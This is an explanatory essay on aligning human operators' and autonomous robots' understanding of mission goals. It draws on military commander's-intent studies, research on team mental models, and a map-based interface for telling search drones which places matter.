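# Aligning human and robot mental models of mission goals

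## What it means for an operator and a robot to agree on a mission's goals

The operator of an autonomous robot directs it and is responsible for what it does. The operator has an outcome in mind, and the robot's software chooses movements based on a stored representation of what the robot is to achieve. Goal alignment is agreement between that outcome and that representation, including the parts of the outcome that the operator never put into words. Engineers took the idea from research on human teams, where its meaning is not settled. In the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research on human-AI teams written with military operations in mind, an expert committee wrote that good teammates need aligned goals but that "the true meaning of goal alignment is unclear".

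### Mental models, human and robot

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works, which the person uses to predict and decide. *On Looking into the Black Box* (Rouse and Morris, 1985), whose definition researchers still quote, defines a mental model by what it lets a person do: describe what a system is for and what it looks like, explain what it is doing, and predict what it will do next. Rouse and Morris worried that the term could cover everything a person knows, in which case research would discover only that people need to know something to do their work, and they admitted that their definition did not fully remove this danger. They also gave a caution that applies to every experiment in this field. Researchers cannot observe a mental model directly, so they infer it from behaviour, and a model that reproduces someone's behaviour may not be the one in that person's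 head.

The robot's counterpart to the operator's mental model is data: a map, a list of actions with their effects, and a statement of what to achieve. In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) distinguish human mental models, machine representations, and the observable compatibility of people's and machines' actions. When they write that a software agent "understands" its work, they mean only the representations it maintains and the actions it produces. Likewise, a robot's "belief" is a stored estimate.

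A shared mental model is knowledge of the task and the team that members hold in compatible form, so that each can anticipate the others. Their knowledge need not be identical. Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues (2017), in *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming*, point out that synchronising all information would overload the people in the team, and recommend sharing only what the work requires. Similarly, the National Academies committee allowed teammates to have quite different individual goals, provided that these do not conflict and everybody understands the overall goal.

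### Goal, priority, constraint, plan and order

Suppose an operator sends a drone to look for a hiker missing in a mountain valley. People loosely call several different things "the mission", and the differences become clear as soon as one writes them down.

| Term | Meaning | In the search |
|---|---|---|
| Mission goal | The outcome the operator wants, with the relative importance of its parts | Find the hiker alive |
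| Priority | How much one part of the goal matters against another | The trail before the meadows |
| Constraint | A limit that holds whatever else happens | Keep out of the helicopter's airspace; land with battery in reserve |
| Plan | The actions chosen to reach the goal | Fly up the valley at 60 metres, photographing the trail |
| Order | The words or commands the operator actually gives | "Search the valley" |

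Suppose a drone sent to search a valley for a hiker finds the valley full of fog. It could fly the planned route and photograph only fog, turn back, wait for the fog to lift, or climb and search the ridge, which is clear. The order and the plan don't settle which it should do, because operators with different goals could have given the same order and approved the same plan. If the operator wants the hiker found as soon as possible, searching the ridge is a sensible use of the battery, because the hiker may also have climbed out of the fog. But if a ground team is waiting at the trailhead and the operator wanted the valley checked so that the team could go elsewhere, searching the ridge wastes time. The drone should instead report at once that it cannot see, so that people can go in on foot.

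Engineers have begun to write some of these distinctions into software. In *EmbodiedIntentBench*, Bhattacharjya, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a set of simulated drone missions in which each request becomes a "contract", C = (G, D, Q, B). G contains the goals and what counts as evidence of meeting them, D the deadlines, Q the reporting duties, and B the limits on energy and communication. The contract specifies what the drone must accomplish but not how. Urgency can rise mid-mission, which shortens the deadlines but doesn't change what the drone is looking for.

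Their results also show the risk of substituting a convenient measure for the goal. In a set of warehouse missions, one image-recognition setup could recognise 87.5 per cent of the visible targets when run over all the recorded pictures, but it completed only 1 of 16 missions. A setup with a lower score completed 14. The simulation accounts for computing time, so a slow setup misses pictures taken while it is still processing an earlier one. An operator who asked for "the best detector" would have been given the first setup, which failed nearly every mission.

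### The four models involved

A working team of an operator and a robot has at least four models. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (Kambhampati, 2019) supplies a notation for them. M^H is the human operator's own model, which includes their goals, capabilities and picture of the situation, and M^R is the robot's. Comparing the operator's goals with the robot's takes only these two. M_h^R is the operator's idea of the robot's goals and abilities, and M_r^H is the robot's estimate of the operator's. The robot also has to estimate M_h^R, since it cannot observe the operator's beliefs directly.

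Goal alignment in the narrow sense is a relation between M^H and M^R, but the operator acts on M_h^R, their belief about the robot's goals. An operator who believes that the drone will move to the ridge in fog will not bother to watch it. If the drone's only goal is in fact "photograph the trail", nobody notices the mistake until the battery is empty. In some systems, software infers what the operator cares about, and the robot's planner uses that estimate as its goals. *Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) takes an early step in that direction with a search-and-rescue platform that records operators' actions and the state of the mission. These records are meant for estimating the probability of each of several possible intentions, but the software to do so is still to come.

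An example from Kambhampati shows how a disagreement about goals differs from one about facts. A commander outside a damaged building and a robot inside it start with the same map, but the robot then finds debris across the shortest path. It can clear the debris and arrive by the route the commander expects, which takes extra effort, or it can take the new best route and tell the commander that the old one is blocked. They still share a goal and differ only in their maps, so one short message is enough to resolve the difference. Kambhampati calls this model reconciliation, and wants the robot to send the smallest correction that makes its behaviour understandable, since a busy commander could not use its entire model. If the commander had cared more about opening that path than about speed, a message about the debris would not have been enough.

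### Agreement is not accuracy, predictability or obedience

An operator and a drone can agree perfectly and both be wrong. Suppose both rank the streams above the trail because lost people often follow water, but this hiker has a broken ankle and has not left the trail. The drone will search efficiently, but in the wrong place.

Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, measured agreement and accuracy separately in 71 combat teams of the Singapore army. Each soldier rated how closely pairs of statements about the team's work belonged together, 91 pairs on tasks and equipment and 91 on teamwork. A program turned each soldier's ratings into a network. Agreement was the overlap between teammates' networks, and accuracy was their overlap with a network averaged from three experienced captains. Three weeks later, assessors scored the teams on six jungle exercises, including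 laying an ambush and evacuating casualties. For the models of tasks and equipment, agreement correlated with performance at 0.29 and accuracy at 0.42 (1 would be a perfect relation), and each still predicted performance when the analysis took account of the other. Agreement and accuracy also correlated with each other at 0.57, and teammates who all match the experts necessarily match one another. But teams can also share what Lim and Klein call misguided priorities, and then coordinate smoothly on something secondary. The questionnaire covered procedures, equipment and teamwork much more than the purpose of any one mission, so the study supports separating agreement from accuracy but doesn't show how large the effect would be for goals.

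Predictability is also distinct from agreement about goals. If the drone always turns for home when its camera goes blind, the operator can foresee what it will do in fog and still want it to do something else. An operator who can predict a bad choice may be able to prevent it, but prediction alone is not enough for control. A NATO working group, summarised by the National Academies, listed it as one of five conditions for meaningful control, along with freedom to choose, the means to affect the system, time to use them, and an adequate understanding of the situation. Predictability can also work against the goal, as when Kambhampati's robot spends effort clearing debris because the commander has that route in mind.

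Obedience is the easiest of the three to confuse with agreement, because they usually lead to the same behaviour. A drone that flies its planned route through thick fog has done as it was told, but it has also used up its battery. A drone that leaves the valley for the ridge disobeys the letter of its order, and whether this is good judgement or a fault depends on the goals of the operator who sent it.

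### How a robot holds a goal

A robot can hold its goal as a set of facts to make true. Chakraborti and colleagues trace this approach to the earliest planning robots, and name STRIPS and PDDL, notations for describing actions, as its usual languages. The program describes the world as a list of statements. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can take it, and effects, which become true afterwards. If the goal is "trail photographed" and "drone at base", a planner searches for a chain of actions after which both statements are true. Anyone who knows the notation can read the goal and check it. But if photography requires clear air and there is fog, no such chain exists and the planner returns nothing. A basic goal of this kind does not express that photographing half the trail would be better than photographing none.

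A reward function does. It is a rule that gives each state or action a number, and the robot's planner tries to make the total as large as possible. A simple version divides the map into cells and scores each by a weighted sum:

r = w₁ × (nearness to the trail) + w₂ × (nearness to a stream)

If nearness runs from 0 to 1 and the weights are 3 for the trail and 1 for water, a cell on the trail and far from water scores 3, a cell on a remote stream scores 1, and the cell where they cross scores 4. The planner then looks for the route with the largest r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes early gains count for more than late ones. The weights express the operator's priorities as numbers. If fog hides the trail cells, the planner can go on to the best of the others, so a reward function degrades more gracefully than a list of facts. It is weaker at enforcing constraints.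 If a forbidden cell scores −5 and the three trail cells behind it score 9 in total, entering the forbidden cell raises the route's total (leaving γ aside). Designers therefore have to enforce hard limits separately or make the penalties enormous. The ridge also adds nothing to a route's score if nobody gave it a weight, however obvious its use would be to a person.

Text is the newest form. The operator writes or says what they want, and a model trained on language, or on language together with images and movements, turns it into action. *GTI* (2026) describes such a system for robots that handle objects. It pairs the instruction for the current step with a predicted picture of what the scene should look like. When something keeps going wrong, the robot backs up, looks again and reassesses which phase of the task it is in, while the purpose of the step stays fixed. Text can include reasons,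 such as "the ground team is waiting on you", which weights and fact lists tend to lose, but the operator cannot inspect the robot's interpretation beforehand as they could read a list of facts. Text also goes out of date without any visible sign. This problem is central to Lindley and colleagues' account of work with software agents, in which goals and plans remain in storage while their significance changes. For example, the instruction "find the hiker" stays the same after another team has found the hiker.

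### Why agreement matters most when the plan fails

Agreement on goals matters even when the plan is good, because a plan is a list of actions chosen under certain assumptions. While those assumptions hold, a robot that follows the list reaches the outcome even if it doesn't represent the reason for any step. When one fails, the remaining options can be ranked only by how well they serve the goal. The operator supplies that ranking if the robot can ask and has time to. Otherwise, the robot acts on whatever goal it has stored. For a similar reason, armies have long had commanders state their intent, meaning the purpose and desired end state of an operation, to guide subordinates when further orders do not arrive.

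As long as the plan works, a robot with the wrong goal behaves like one with the right goal, so a run of successful missions is weak evidence of alignment. *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in factories, where intentions are spread across operators' heads, configuration files and control code, and a divergence becomes visible only through its consequences.

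*Are you with me?* (2026) states that similar mental models help human teams particularly under time pressure and in ambiguous conditions. This claim rests on a laboratory experiment from 2000 with two-person teams. Lim and Klein describe that experiment's results more modestly: teams with similar models coordinated better, and teams that coordinated better performed better, but the direct link between similar models and performance was not significant. Lim and Klein did find a direct link in their own study of 71 combat teams, and they suggest this was because soldiers under an ambush have no time to talk. That explanation is reasonable, but all the teams trained for the same high-pressure work, so the study has no low-pressure group for comparison.

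Designers can foresee some failures and write the response in advance, so knowing the mission's goal helps a robot mainly with the failures they didn't foresee. The running example in *Plan your Self-Adaptation! Ontology-Mediated Task and Architecture Co-adaptation Planning for Robots* (2026) is an underwater vehicle that searches for a pipeline and then inspects it. If its battery runs critically low, it breaks off to recharge. In murky water, it switches to a lower search altitude and continues with the same task plan, which it can do without anyone conveying the purpose of the inspection to it.

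One moment of agreement does not last for a whole mission. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, argue that when systems can revise their own plans, people and machines have to stay aligned as plans unfold and priorities shift. They add that a team may have shared awareness and still have lost effective oversight. Their argument is theoretical, with no experiment behind it, and applies most strongly to robots with a good deal of freedom.

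### The case for closer control

Alternatively, the operator can steer the drone directly, so that only the operator needs to know the goal. With a live picture and a control stick, the operator sees a gap in the fog and flies through it. The drone needs no representation of the hiker's importance, so it can't have a wrong one. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, whose objections the National Academies committee discusses, dislikes calling machines "teammates". He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "tele-bots", which make clear that the machine serves the person's goals and that the person is in charge. The committee saw merit in this view but kept the team metaphor, while insisting that humans should lead.

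Close control is the better choice when the radio link is fast and dependable, each robot has an operator's full attention, and a single wrong act would be irreversible. It also suits goals that the operator can recognise but not state. It works less well when any of these conditions no longer holds. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) regard detailed control of military robots as micro-management. In *Meaningful Human Command*, they list narrow bandwidth, delay, intermittent signals and a growing number of robots per soldier among the ordinary conditions of such work. When the drone loses signal behind the ridge, the operator can't steer it, and it has only its stored goal. Most real systems fall somewhere between these extremes, with the operator setting and revising priorities and the robot choosing its own route.

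### The claim that alignment should resemble human communication

Ray, Pandey and Ahmed (2026), in *Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments*, describe an interface through which rescuers tell a search drone which places matter. They hold that directing a robot well in uncertain surroundings requires carefully aligning human and robot mental models, above all on mission goals. They add that people should be able to do this flexibly and intuitively in difficult situations, ideally in a way that reflects how human teammates communicate.

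The first part follows fairly directly from the argument about failing plans. The second is a design principle and needs separate evidence. There is a reasonable case against it. The National Academies committee doubted that natural language is the best medium for such teams, because it is ambiguous, and noted that handlers and working animals communicate through signals and pilots use brevity codes. A trained rescuer might find a terse code quicker than a conversation.

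Flexibility and intuitiveness can both be measured. Measures of flexibility could include how many kinds of input a system accepts (points on a map, sketches, phrases, rankings), whether an operator can add something during the mission that the designers left out, such as the edge of a fog bank, and how long the robot takes to revise its priorities. For intuitiveness, they could include the minutes of training and the number of separate inputs an operator needs, or the score on a standard questionnaire such as the System Usability Scale, which runs from 0 to 100 and on which 68 or more is above average. These measures don't capture alignment, because people may enjoy an interface that leaves the drone with the wrong priorities. A test therefore also has to compare the robot's priorities with the operator's. The comparison with human teammates also requires measuring how well a competent subordinate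 recovers the same goals from the same instructions.

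## How well army officers understood their commanders' goals

To judge whether a robot recovers its operator's goals as a human teammate would, we need to know how often human teammates succeed. Armies are a good place to measure this because officers write down the purpose of an operation and expect their subordinates to act on it. Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, tested sixteen US Army company commanders on surprises that their orders did not cover. The company commanders chose what their superior wanted in 34 to 53 per cent of cases, depending on how strictly the answers are scored.

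### Commander's intent and the back-brief

Commander's intent is the army term for a commander's statement of purpose and end state. The US Army modelled it on Auftragstaktik, or mission-oriented command, which the German army developed in the early nineteenth century, soon after Napoleon had beaten armies that relied on rigid lines and blind obedience. German commanders gave up some control so that subordinates would act on their own when a battle became confused. This depended on trust between subordinates, who used their own judgement, and superiors, who knew them personally and supported any action they took in good faith.

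The US Army added commander's intent to its main operations manual in 1982, after a decade of centralised decision-making and a failed attempt to rescue hostages in Iran. The 1993 edition defined it as a concise statement that people two levels down must understand, and that should focus them "even when the plan and concept of the operation no longer apply". The definition covered what the statement should contain, but not the trust and personal acquaintance that the German practice had relied on.

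This kind of freedom can leave units uncoordinated. In the Sinai campaign of 1956, the Israeli general Moshe Dayan gave brigade commanders a destination, a direction and a deadline, and told them not to ask for more troops. At one point a brigade watched while two others fought for an objective, and Dayan later blamed the lack of overall control. Shattuck and Woods describe a general trade-off in which subordinates cannot adapt when their orders are detailed, but may fail to coordinate when they have complete autonomy.

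Armies check understanding with a back-brief, in which the subordinate explains the resulting plan to the commander before the operation starts (some robots read instructions back for the same reason). The commander can then correct a plan that doesn't serve the purpose. Every company commander in Shattuck's study gave a back-brief, so the study measured the misunderstanding that remained after the army's usual check.

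### Sixteen officers and two surprises each

Lawrence Shattuck, an army officer who taught at the US Military Academy, ran the study with two armour battalions, a mechanised infantry battalion and a ground cavalry squadron. Each battalion commander received a brigade order, based on a real training scenario, to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. The battalion commander and staff had a week to turn this into their own order, including a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write theirs, and briefed them back. They believed they were practising writing orders, and only the battalion commanders and their operations officers knew the research was about intent.

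An investigator read all the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, something prevented the companies from completing their own task, but they could still achieve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, the companies had completed their task with little difficulty and had to decide what to do next. Shattuck and Woods judged that the statement of intent contained enough information for the companies to decide what to do in both cases.

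Each battalion commander described what the company commanders should do. The company commanders then considered the same reports, thinking aloud on video. The battalion commanders watched the tapes and decided whether each response matched their intent. Former battalion commanders also watched as neutral observers and commented on how intent had passed through each unit.

Sixteen officers each responded to two reports, giving 32 episodes. The battalion commanders accepted 17 responses as matches. In three of these, the company commander had misread the information and decided to stay put, which happened to be what the battalion commander wanted. In another three, the decision differed substantially from the battalion commander's own, but the battalion commander accepted it because the officer was "thinking along the right lines".

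| Way of counting | Matches out of 32 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Every response the battalion commander accepted | 17 | 53% |
| Leaving out the three lucky matches | 14 | 44% |
| Also leaving out the three that differed in substance | 11 | 34% |

### How the officers succeeded and failed

Company commanders who matched their superior's intent began by working out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the procedures and the statement of intent in the battalion order, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before moving. The unsuccessful commanders generally didn't mention the statement of intent. This suggests that many of them failed because they never went back to the statement, rather than because its wording was unclear, although officers thinking aloud don't say everything they think and may have absorbed the purpose without citing it.

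The other mistakes varied. One officer decided to move the company to a new position without enough time to get there, so the enemy would have hit its flank on the way. A few put off acting until they had more information. Some knew the status of enemy units but left it out of their picture of the battle. Others kept to their assigned task even after a major event nearby put the battalion's larger aim at risk. The two levels of command also sometimes disagreed about what standard military terms meant, and an officer who understands "delay" differently from the battalion commander can easily make the wrong decision.

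Only some of these are failures to share a goal. The officer who misjudged the time needed to move may have had exactly the same goal as the battalion commander. The officers who kept to their assigned task while the larger aim was being lost come closer to a failure of goal alignment, because they put the order above its purpose. Shattuck and Woods cite earlier research that found a similar division among nuclear power plant operators. Some kept following rules after circumstances had changed, and others departed from the rules without knowing enough to do it well. A robot could fail in either way, and each failure would need a different remedy.

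The company commanders had worked for their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and those who had served longer were not noticeably better at matching their commanders' intent. With only sixteen officers, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, but it does not support the idea that people come to understand each other's goals simply by working together for long enough.

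### How far to trust the 34 per cent

The sample is small, with only 32 episodes. If they were independent, the 95 per cent confidence intervals would be about 20 to 52 per cent for the 34 per cent figure and about 36 to 69 per cent for the 53 per cent figure. The real uncertainty is larger because each officer supplied two episodes and each battalion eight. There are too few data to distinguish a true rate of one in four from one in two, but it is very unlikely that these officers would have matched their commanders nine times out of ten.

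The scoring was also strict. A response matched only if the officer chose much the same action as the battalion commander, even though the point of stating an intent is to leave the choice of action open. An officer who found another good way to serve the purpose could count as a failure. The researchers also reviewed the 17 accepted responses and rejected six, but reported restoring none of the responses that had been rejected, so the reported changes only lowered the number of matches. However, the battalion commanders knew what the study was about and were judging their own subordinates, which is a reason to expect them to be generous.

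The 44 per cent figure may be the most useful of the three for comparison with robots. It is based on the judgement of the person responsible for the operation and excludes correct answers that rested on a misreading. That exclusion matters because a robot that acts correctly by luck in one mission will probably make a mistake in another.

It is also hard to tell how much the statements of intent contributed, because no group of officers received the plan without the intent. A company in a defensive position has few options. One is to stay put, which was the decision in all three lucky matches. Some of the other matches might have come from ordinary tactical sense. The investigator wrote the reports to disrupt the plan, so the figures describe how officers performed when surprised, not how often they understand orders in general.

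The back-briefs did not prevent more of this because a back-brief tests whether the subordinate's plan fits the situation that both people expect. Shattuck and Woods point out that the subordinate usually has to interpret the intent later, in a different situation. A company commander can explain a sound plan for holding a hill without revealing what they would do if the enemy went round it. Shattuck and Woods therefore suggest asking subordinates how they would apply the intent in hypothetical situations. For the drone searching a foggy valley, the equivalent check would be to ask before launch how it would respond to fog, as well as reviewing its route.

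### Statements that prescribe a route

Part of the problem is what commanders write. The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 statements of intent, which ranged from 21 to 484 words, with most between 76 and 200. Later army guidance, quoted in the magazine Armchair General, recommends three to five sentences that are easy to remember. A 484-word statement is hard to remember during a battle, but a statement's content matters more than its length.

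One brigade commander at the army's National Training Center in California took pride in writing clear statements of intent. An example from an exercise there begins with the purpose of protecting the rear of the corps and the build-up of the forces arriving behind it. Most of the rest describes the method, assigning one unit to infiltrate and hold a particular hill and another to pin down the enemy's main body and destroy it with an enveloping attack. A unit that failed at its listed task would have failed to carry out the intent, even if it had found another way to protect the corps.

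Later in the same exercise, a battalion commander asked for clarification of his battalion's mission. The brigade commander, somewhat frustrated, answered that the battalion had to get this one thing right, or another task force would not be able to get through. Shattuck considers this arguably a clearer statement of intent than the written one. It gives a priority and the reason for it, and an officer who knows the reason can look for another way to let the task force through. But the brigade commander said it only after a subordinate asked, and it could not have replaced the written order, because the other units also needed to know where everyone would be.

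Shattuck and Woods explain the weakness of such orders with a distinction from computer science. The solution to a problem can be a path (a series of steps) or a state (a condition to bring about). The army defines intent in terms of the state, but officers learned to include purpose, method and end state, and in the study the method was often so specific that it fixed a path. A path is still useful if the planners foresaw what goes wrong, because they can attach a contingency plan. When nobody foresaw the obstacle, the subordinate needs to know which outcomes are acceptable and which limits still apply.

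### What improved understanding

*A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent* (Winner, Freeman and colleagues, 2007) compared two ways of writing a statement of intent, using a simulated law-enforcement task. One specified the actions the commander preferred, and the other gave the values by which to rank actions. When the mission changed unexpectedly, commanders and subordinates agreed more about the best actions if the statement had given values.

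Their measure of agreement is useful beyond that experiment. Commander and subordinate each rank the same set of possible actions, and the researcher calculates how closely the two rankings correspond. A common formula for this is

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of actions and d is the difference between the two ranks that an action received. Suppose there are four actions: evacuate the neighbours, block the road, search the building and wait. If the subordinate swaps the commander's top two and agrees about the others, the differences are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and r is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. Shattuck's method would probably have scored this subordinate as a plain mismatch. Ranking shows that the two people nearly agree, and it requires no decision about which differences are substantial.

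A list of preferred actions gives no guidance on actions that aren't on it, and an unexpected change tends to make such actions relevant. A stated value, such as "Protecting bystanders matters more than making an arrest", also applies to options that nobody had thought of when the commander wrote it. The weights in a robot's reward function have the same advantage over a list of waypoints.

Even a good statement of a commander's intent leaves things out. *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion* (Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani, 2014) uses a distinction between explicit intent, which is what the commander's words express, and implicit intent, which covers the expectations and limits behind them. Two commanders can issue identical statements and want different things. One of the paper's training scenarios begins with the intent "Mission first. People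 always." A deployed soldier is having trouble in his marriage, and a comrade back from leave reports seeing the soldier's wife flirting with other men. The leader asks whether anyone should tell him, and whether the answer would change if he were about to go on leave. The stated intent doesn't settle these questions because it names two things the commander cares about without making clear how to balance them.

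The training uses a pocket-sized folding card. The leader describes a situation, changes it with a "what if" question, asks the subordinates for both their answer and their reasoning, and then explains how the answer compares with what the leader would want. While developing the card, the researchers noticed that many commanders asked one "what if" after another without discussing why an answer was right or wrong, so the card includes an instruction to finish one before starting the next.

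In the trial, 166 soldiers in 49 teams discussed two scenarios, one tactical and one social, for 45 to 75 minutes. Afterwards, subordinates' questionnaire answers matched their leader's significantly better than before, and 70 per cent of participants reported learning something about the leader's intent. Their ratings were only mildly positive, at 3.67 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.48 for learning. The researchers saw large differences in how well leaders ran the discussion.

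This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because no comparison group spent the same hour on something else. Some of the teams were strangers with a leader picked at random, and strangers would learn something about each other in almost any conversation. The outcome was also measured by questionnaire, so the study doesn't show whether these soldiers would have done better on surprises like Shattuck's. *Checklist- and algorithm-based simulation training produce comparable improvements* (2026) has a similar limitation. It randomly assigned 29 hospital trauma teams (186 members) to one of two kinds of simulation training. After both kinds, team members agreed more about who was responsible for what and how they should communicate, with no significant difference between the two. But every team was trained, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from the effect of answering the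 same questions twice.

Shattuck had proposed turning the experiment into an exercise in which a commander and the subordinates separately answer the same surprise reports on video, then watch the tapes together and discuss where their reasoning diverged. None of these studies compared the exercise with the card, but both methods reveal disagreements before they can do damage.

### Similar mental models and team performance

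*The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (Mathieu, Goodwin, Heffner and colleagues, 2000) is the best-known laboratory test of whether teams perform better when their members think alike. Fifty-six pairs of undergraduates flew missions in a flight-combat simulation on a personal computer. The experimenters turned each partner's paired ratings into a network and compared the networks, as Lim and Klein later did. How well the partners worked together fully explained the link between similar models and better performance, so thinking alike seems to have helped by improving coordination. But the experimenters measured similarity and didn't create it, so some other quality of a good pair could have produced both the similarity and the performance.

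The same research group's later laboratory study, from 2005, had more mixed results. Lim and Klein report that similar models of the task predicted performance in that study, but similar models of teamwork did not. In Lim and Klein's own study of combat teams, teamwork models were positively related to performance, but less strongly than task models were. The correlations for teamwork were 0.21 for agreement between teammates and 0.23 for accuracy.

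After ten weeks together, two members of the same team shared on average only about 20 per cent of the links in their networks of related ideas. The three experienced captains who supplied the standard of accuracy had an average similarity of 71 per cent on tasks. Most teams were close to the 20 per cent average, so the study compares teams with slightly more and slightly less agreement and can't show what close agreement would achieve.

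The best source for the overall size of the effect is *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 65 studies. Its main result is a correlation of 0.38 between team cognition and performance, from 3,512 teams, after a correction for unreliable measurement. Team cognition here includes cases where team members know different things and know whom to ask. For similarity of mental models alone, the correlation with performance is 0.30, from 1,852 teams. If similarity and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.30 means that about 60 per cent of teams with above-average similarity also perform above average, compared with 50 per cent if there were no relation.

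The correlation between similarity and team performance is 0.37 when people rate the performance and 0.25 when it is measured objectively, such as by a simulation score or the number of targets destroyed. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus had expected a gap like this for team cognition in general, partly because raters may give credit for smooth teamwork as well as for results. The lower figure is the safer one to use for missions because their success depends on whether the team finds the hiker.

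Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017) repeated the analysis under the same title with 128 studies. The overall correlation was nearly the same, at 0.35, but one finding reversed. In 2010, performance had correlated more strongly with knowing who knows what (0.44) than with holding similar or accurate models (0.32). In the larger set, these correlations were 0.29 and 0.39. The researchers suggest that modern teams are more specialised and spread out, and so depend more on a common understanding of the task. The reversal came from adding studies, so it could also mean that neither ranking is very stable. Team cognition still helped explain performance after the researchers allowed for team cohesion and how well the teams worked together, raising the share of the variation explained from 12 to 17 per cent.

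As with Lim and Klein's questionnaire, very little of this research measures agreement about what a mission is for. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues cite a study of combat teams in which agreement on the team's goals mattered more for success than specialised expertise. This is closer to goal alignment than most of the evidence, but it is only one study.

The average also hides large differences between teams. *Conditioning team cognition*, a later meta-analysis, found that team cognition matters most for performance when a team has little else to support it, such as its mix of members, leadership, structure or technology. This evidence comes from human teams. If it carries over to robots, agreement would matter most to operators who cannot steer the robot directly.

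## How rescuers tell a search drone which places matter

An operator can tell a search drone how much each place matters, like the commanders in Winner and colleagues' experiment who stated values instead of preferred actions. Ray and colleagues built RINAO (Responsive Interface for iNtuitive Aircraft Operation) for this purpose. The operator makes a few marks on a map, and the software uses them to estimate how much the operator cares about every part of the search area.

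### An overdue backpacker near Brainard Lake

Hunter Ray, who led the work, is a volunteer rescuer in Boulder County, Colorado, and based RINAO's test scenario on that experience. In the scenario, a text message wakes a rescuer at 6 a.m. on 11 October. A backpacker is overdue in the Indian Peaks Wilderness, and the search will start from the Brainard Lake recreation area. At the command post, the rescuer learns that the missing man is 23, in "OK" shape, and may have tried to reach Pawnee Peak after camping overnight. The possible search area covers hundreds of square miles, and other information changes where it makes sense to look.

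| Information | Effect on the search |
|---|---|
| His car has been on the east side of the lake since 9 October, an uncommon starting point for Pawnee Peak | He may have taken an unusual route or changed his destination |
| Unexpected snow and high winds arrived the day before | He may have sheltered where the land blocks wind from the west |
| The caller is his recent ex-girlfriend | He may be in distress, so rescuers look more closely at cliffs |
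| Early reports mention recent campsites in the northern and southern valleys | Both valleys deserve a search |
| Another team is searching the northern valley | The drone is more useful in the southern valley |
| The drone's task is a "hasty search" | It should sweep quickly along trails and other linear features |

The other team's position matters because it changes what the drone can add to the search, even though it is unrelated to where the man is.

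Records of past searches only partly show which places matter. An international database covering more than 5,000 lost-person incidents is meant to give planners probabilities of where someone might be, but *Limitations of ISRID Statistics* warns that it gives no weight to local history, terrain or the points where a lost person had to make a decision. Although the database can offer a reasonable first estimate for a missing hiker, it doesn't include details of the current search, such as that this hiker parked on the unexpected side of the lake or that a second team is already in the northern valley.

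Drone crews face the same variety. *A Review of the Operational Use of UAS in Public Safety* (Ray, Singer and Ahmed, 2022) examined 114 incidents in which emergency services used drones. It found that circumstances can vary drastically between missions and within a single one, even with the same aircraft and crew. It advised researchers against building highly sophisticated autonomy meant to work immediately with little supervision, because such autonomy tends to be brittle. RINAO follows that advice by having the rescuer interpret the radio messages, the weather and the break-up, and provide only the geographical conclusions.

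### Points, priorities, sketches and phrases

A rescuer assigned to the southern valley might begin by sketching it as a shape with up to 20 corners and naming it. To use the sketch, the rescuer builds a phrase from menus, choosing "Go" or "Don't Go", then a relation (inside, near, outside or one of eight compass directions), and then the name of a sketched area. One possible phrase is "Go inside the southern valley", and Ray and colleagues give the example "Go West of the Field". Because the phrases come from menus, the software doesn't have to interpret free-form language.

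The operator can also make a map feature a priority with one selection. The map already contains trails, roads, structures, bodies of water, tree cover and "flow lines", which are streams, dells and other features that channel water. Each area the operator sketches becomes another feature. The operator can also place blue points on locations to visit and red points on locations to avoid.

Operators can combine these inputs. *Human-Centered Autonomy for UAS Target Search* (Ray, Laouar and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version with the example of a fly-fisherman who fails to return from a day trip. The operator sets trails and "Section A" as priorities, asks for a search north of a bridge and inside Section A, and places visit points along a river and avoid points near buildings. The five rescuers who tried that version drew their inputs on paper maps, and the researchers entered them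 into the software afterwards. The 2026 version lets operators enter everything themselves and see the result.

Rescuers can often enter the same instruction in more than one way. To keep the drone in the southern valley, some rescuers in the 2026 trial asked it to go inside areas there, one asked it not to go inside the northern valley, and another drew a no-fly area over the northern valley. People would probably understand all three as the same order, but a no-fly area in RINAO is shorthand for a high-priority "Go outside" phrase, which favours every place outside the northern valley, including places nobody asked the drone to search.

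The phrase also doesn't bar the drone from the northern valley. As with other reward functions, the planner would have to enforce a flight restriction separately.

### From a few marks to a value for every cell

RINAO divides the search area into square cells, which were 100 metres wide in the trial. For each kind of map feature, the software measures the distance d from the cell to the nearest example and calculates

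f = exp(−d / resolution)

where the resolution is the width of a cell. A trail running through the cell gives 1, a trail 100 metres away gives 0.37, and one 300 metres away gives 0.05. The operator can choose a different resolution, but this changes more than the level of detail. With cells 500 metres wide, the trail 100 metres away would count as 0.82, so the influence of every trail, stream and building would spread further across the map.

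Phrases need a different calculation, because "west of the field" has no sharp boundary. The software divides the map around the sketch into regions and gives each cell a score for each region. A softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. In a simplified case, a cell might score 2 for the west side of the field, 1 for the inside and 0 for the north side, which gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software then converts the regions into everyday labels, since a cell near a corner may count partly as west and partly as north-west. The result is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well "west of the field" describes the cell.

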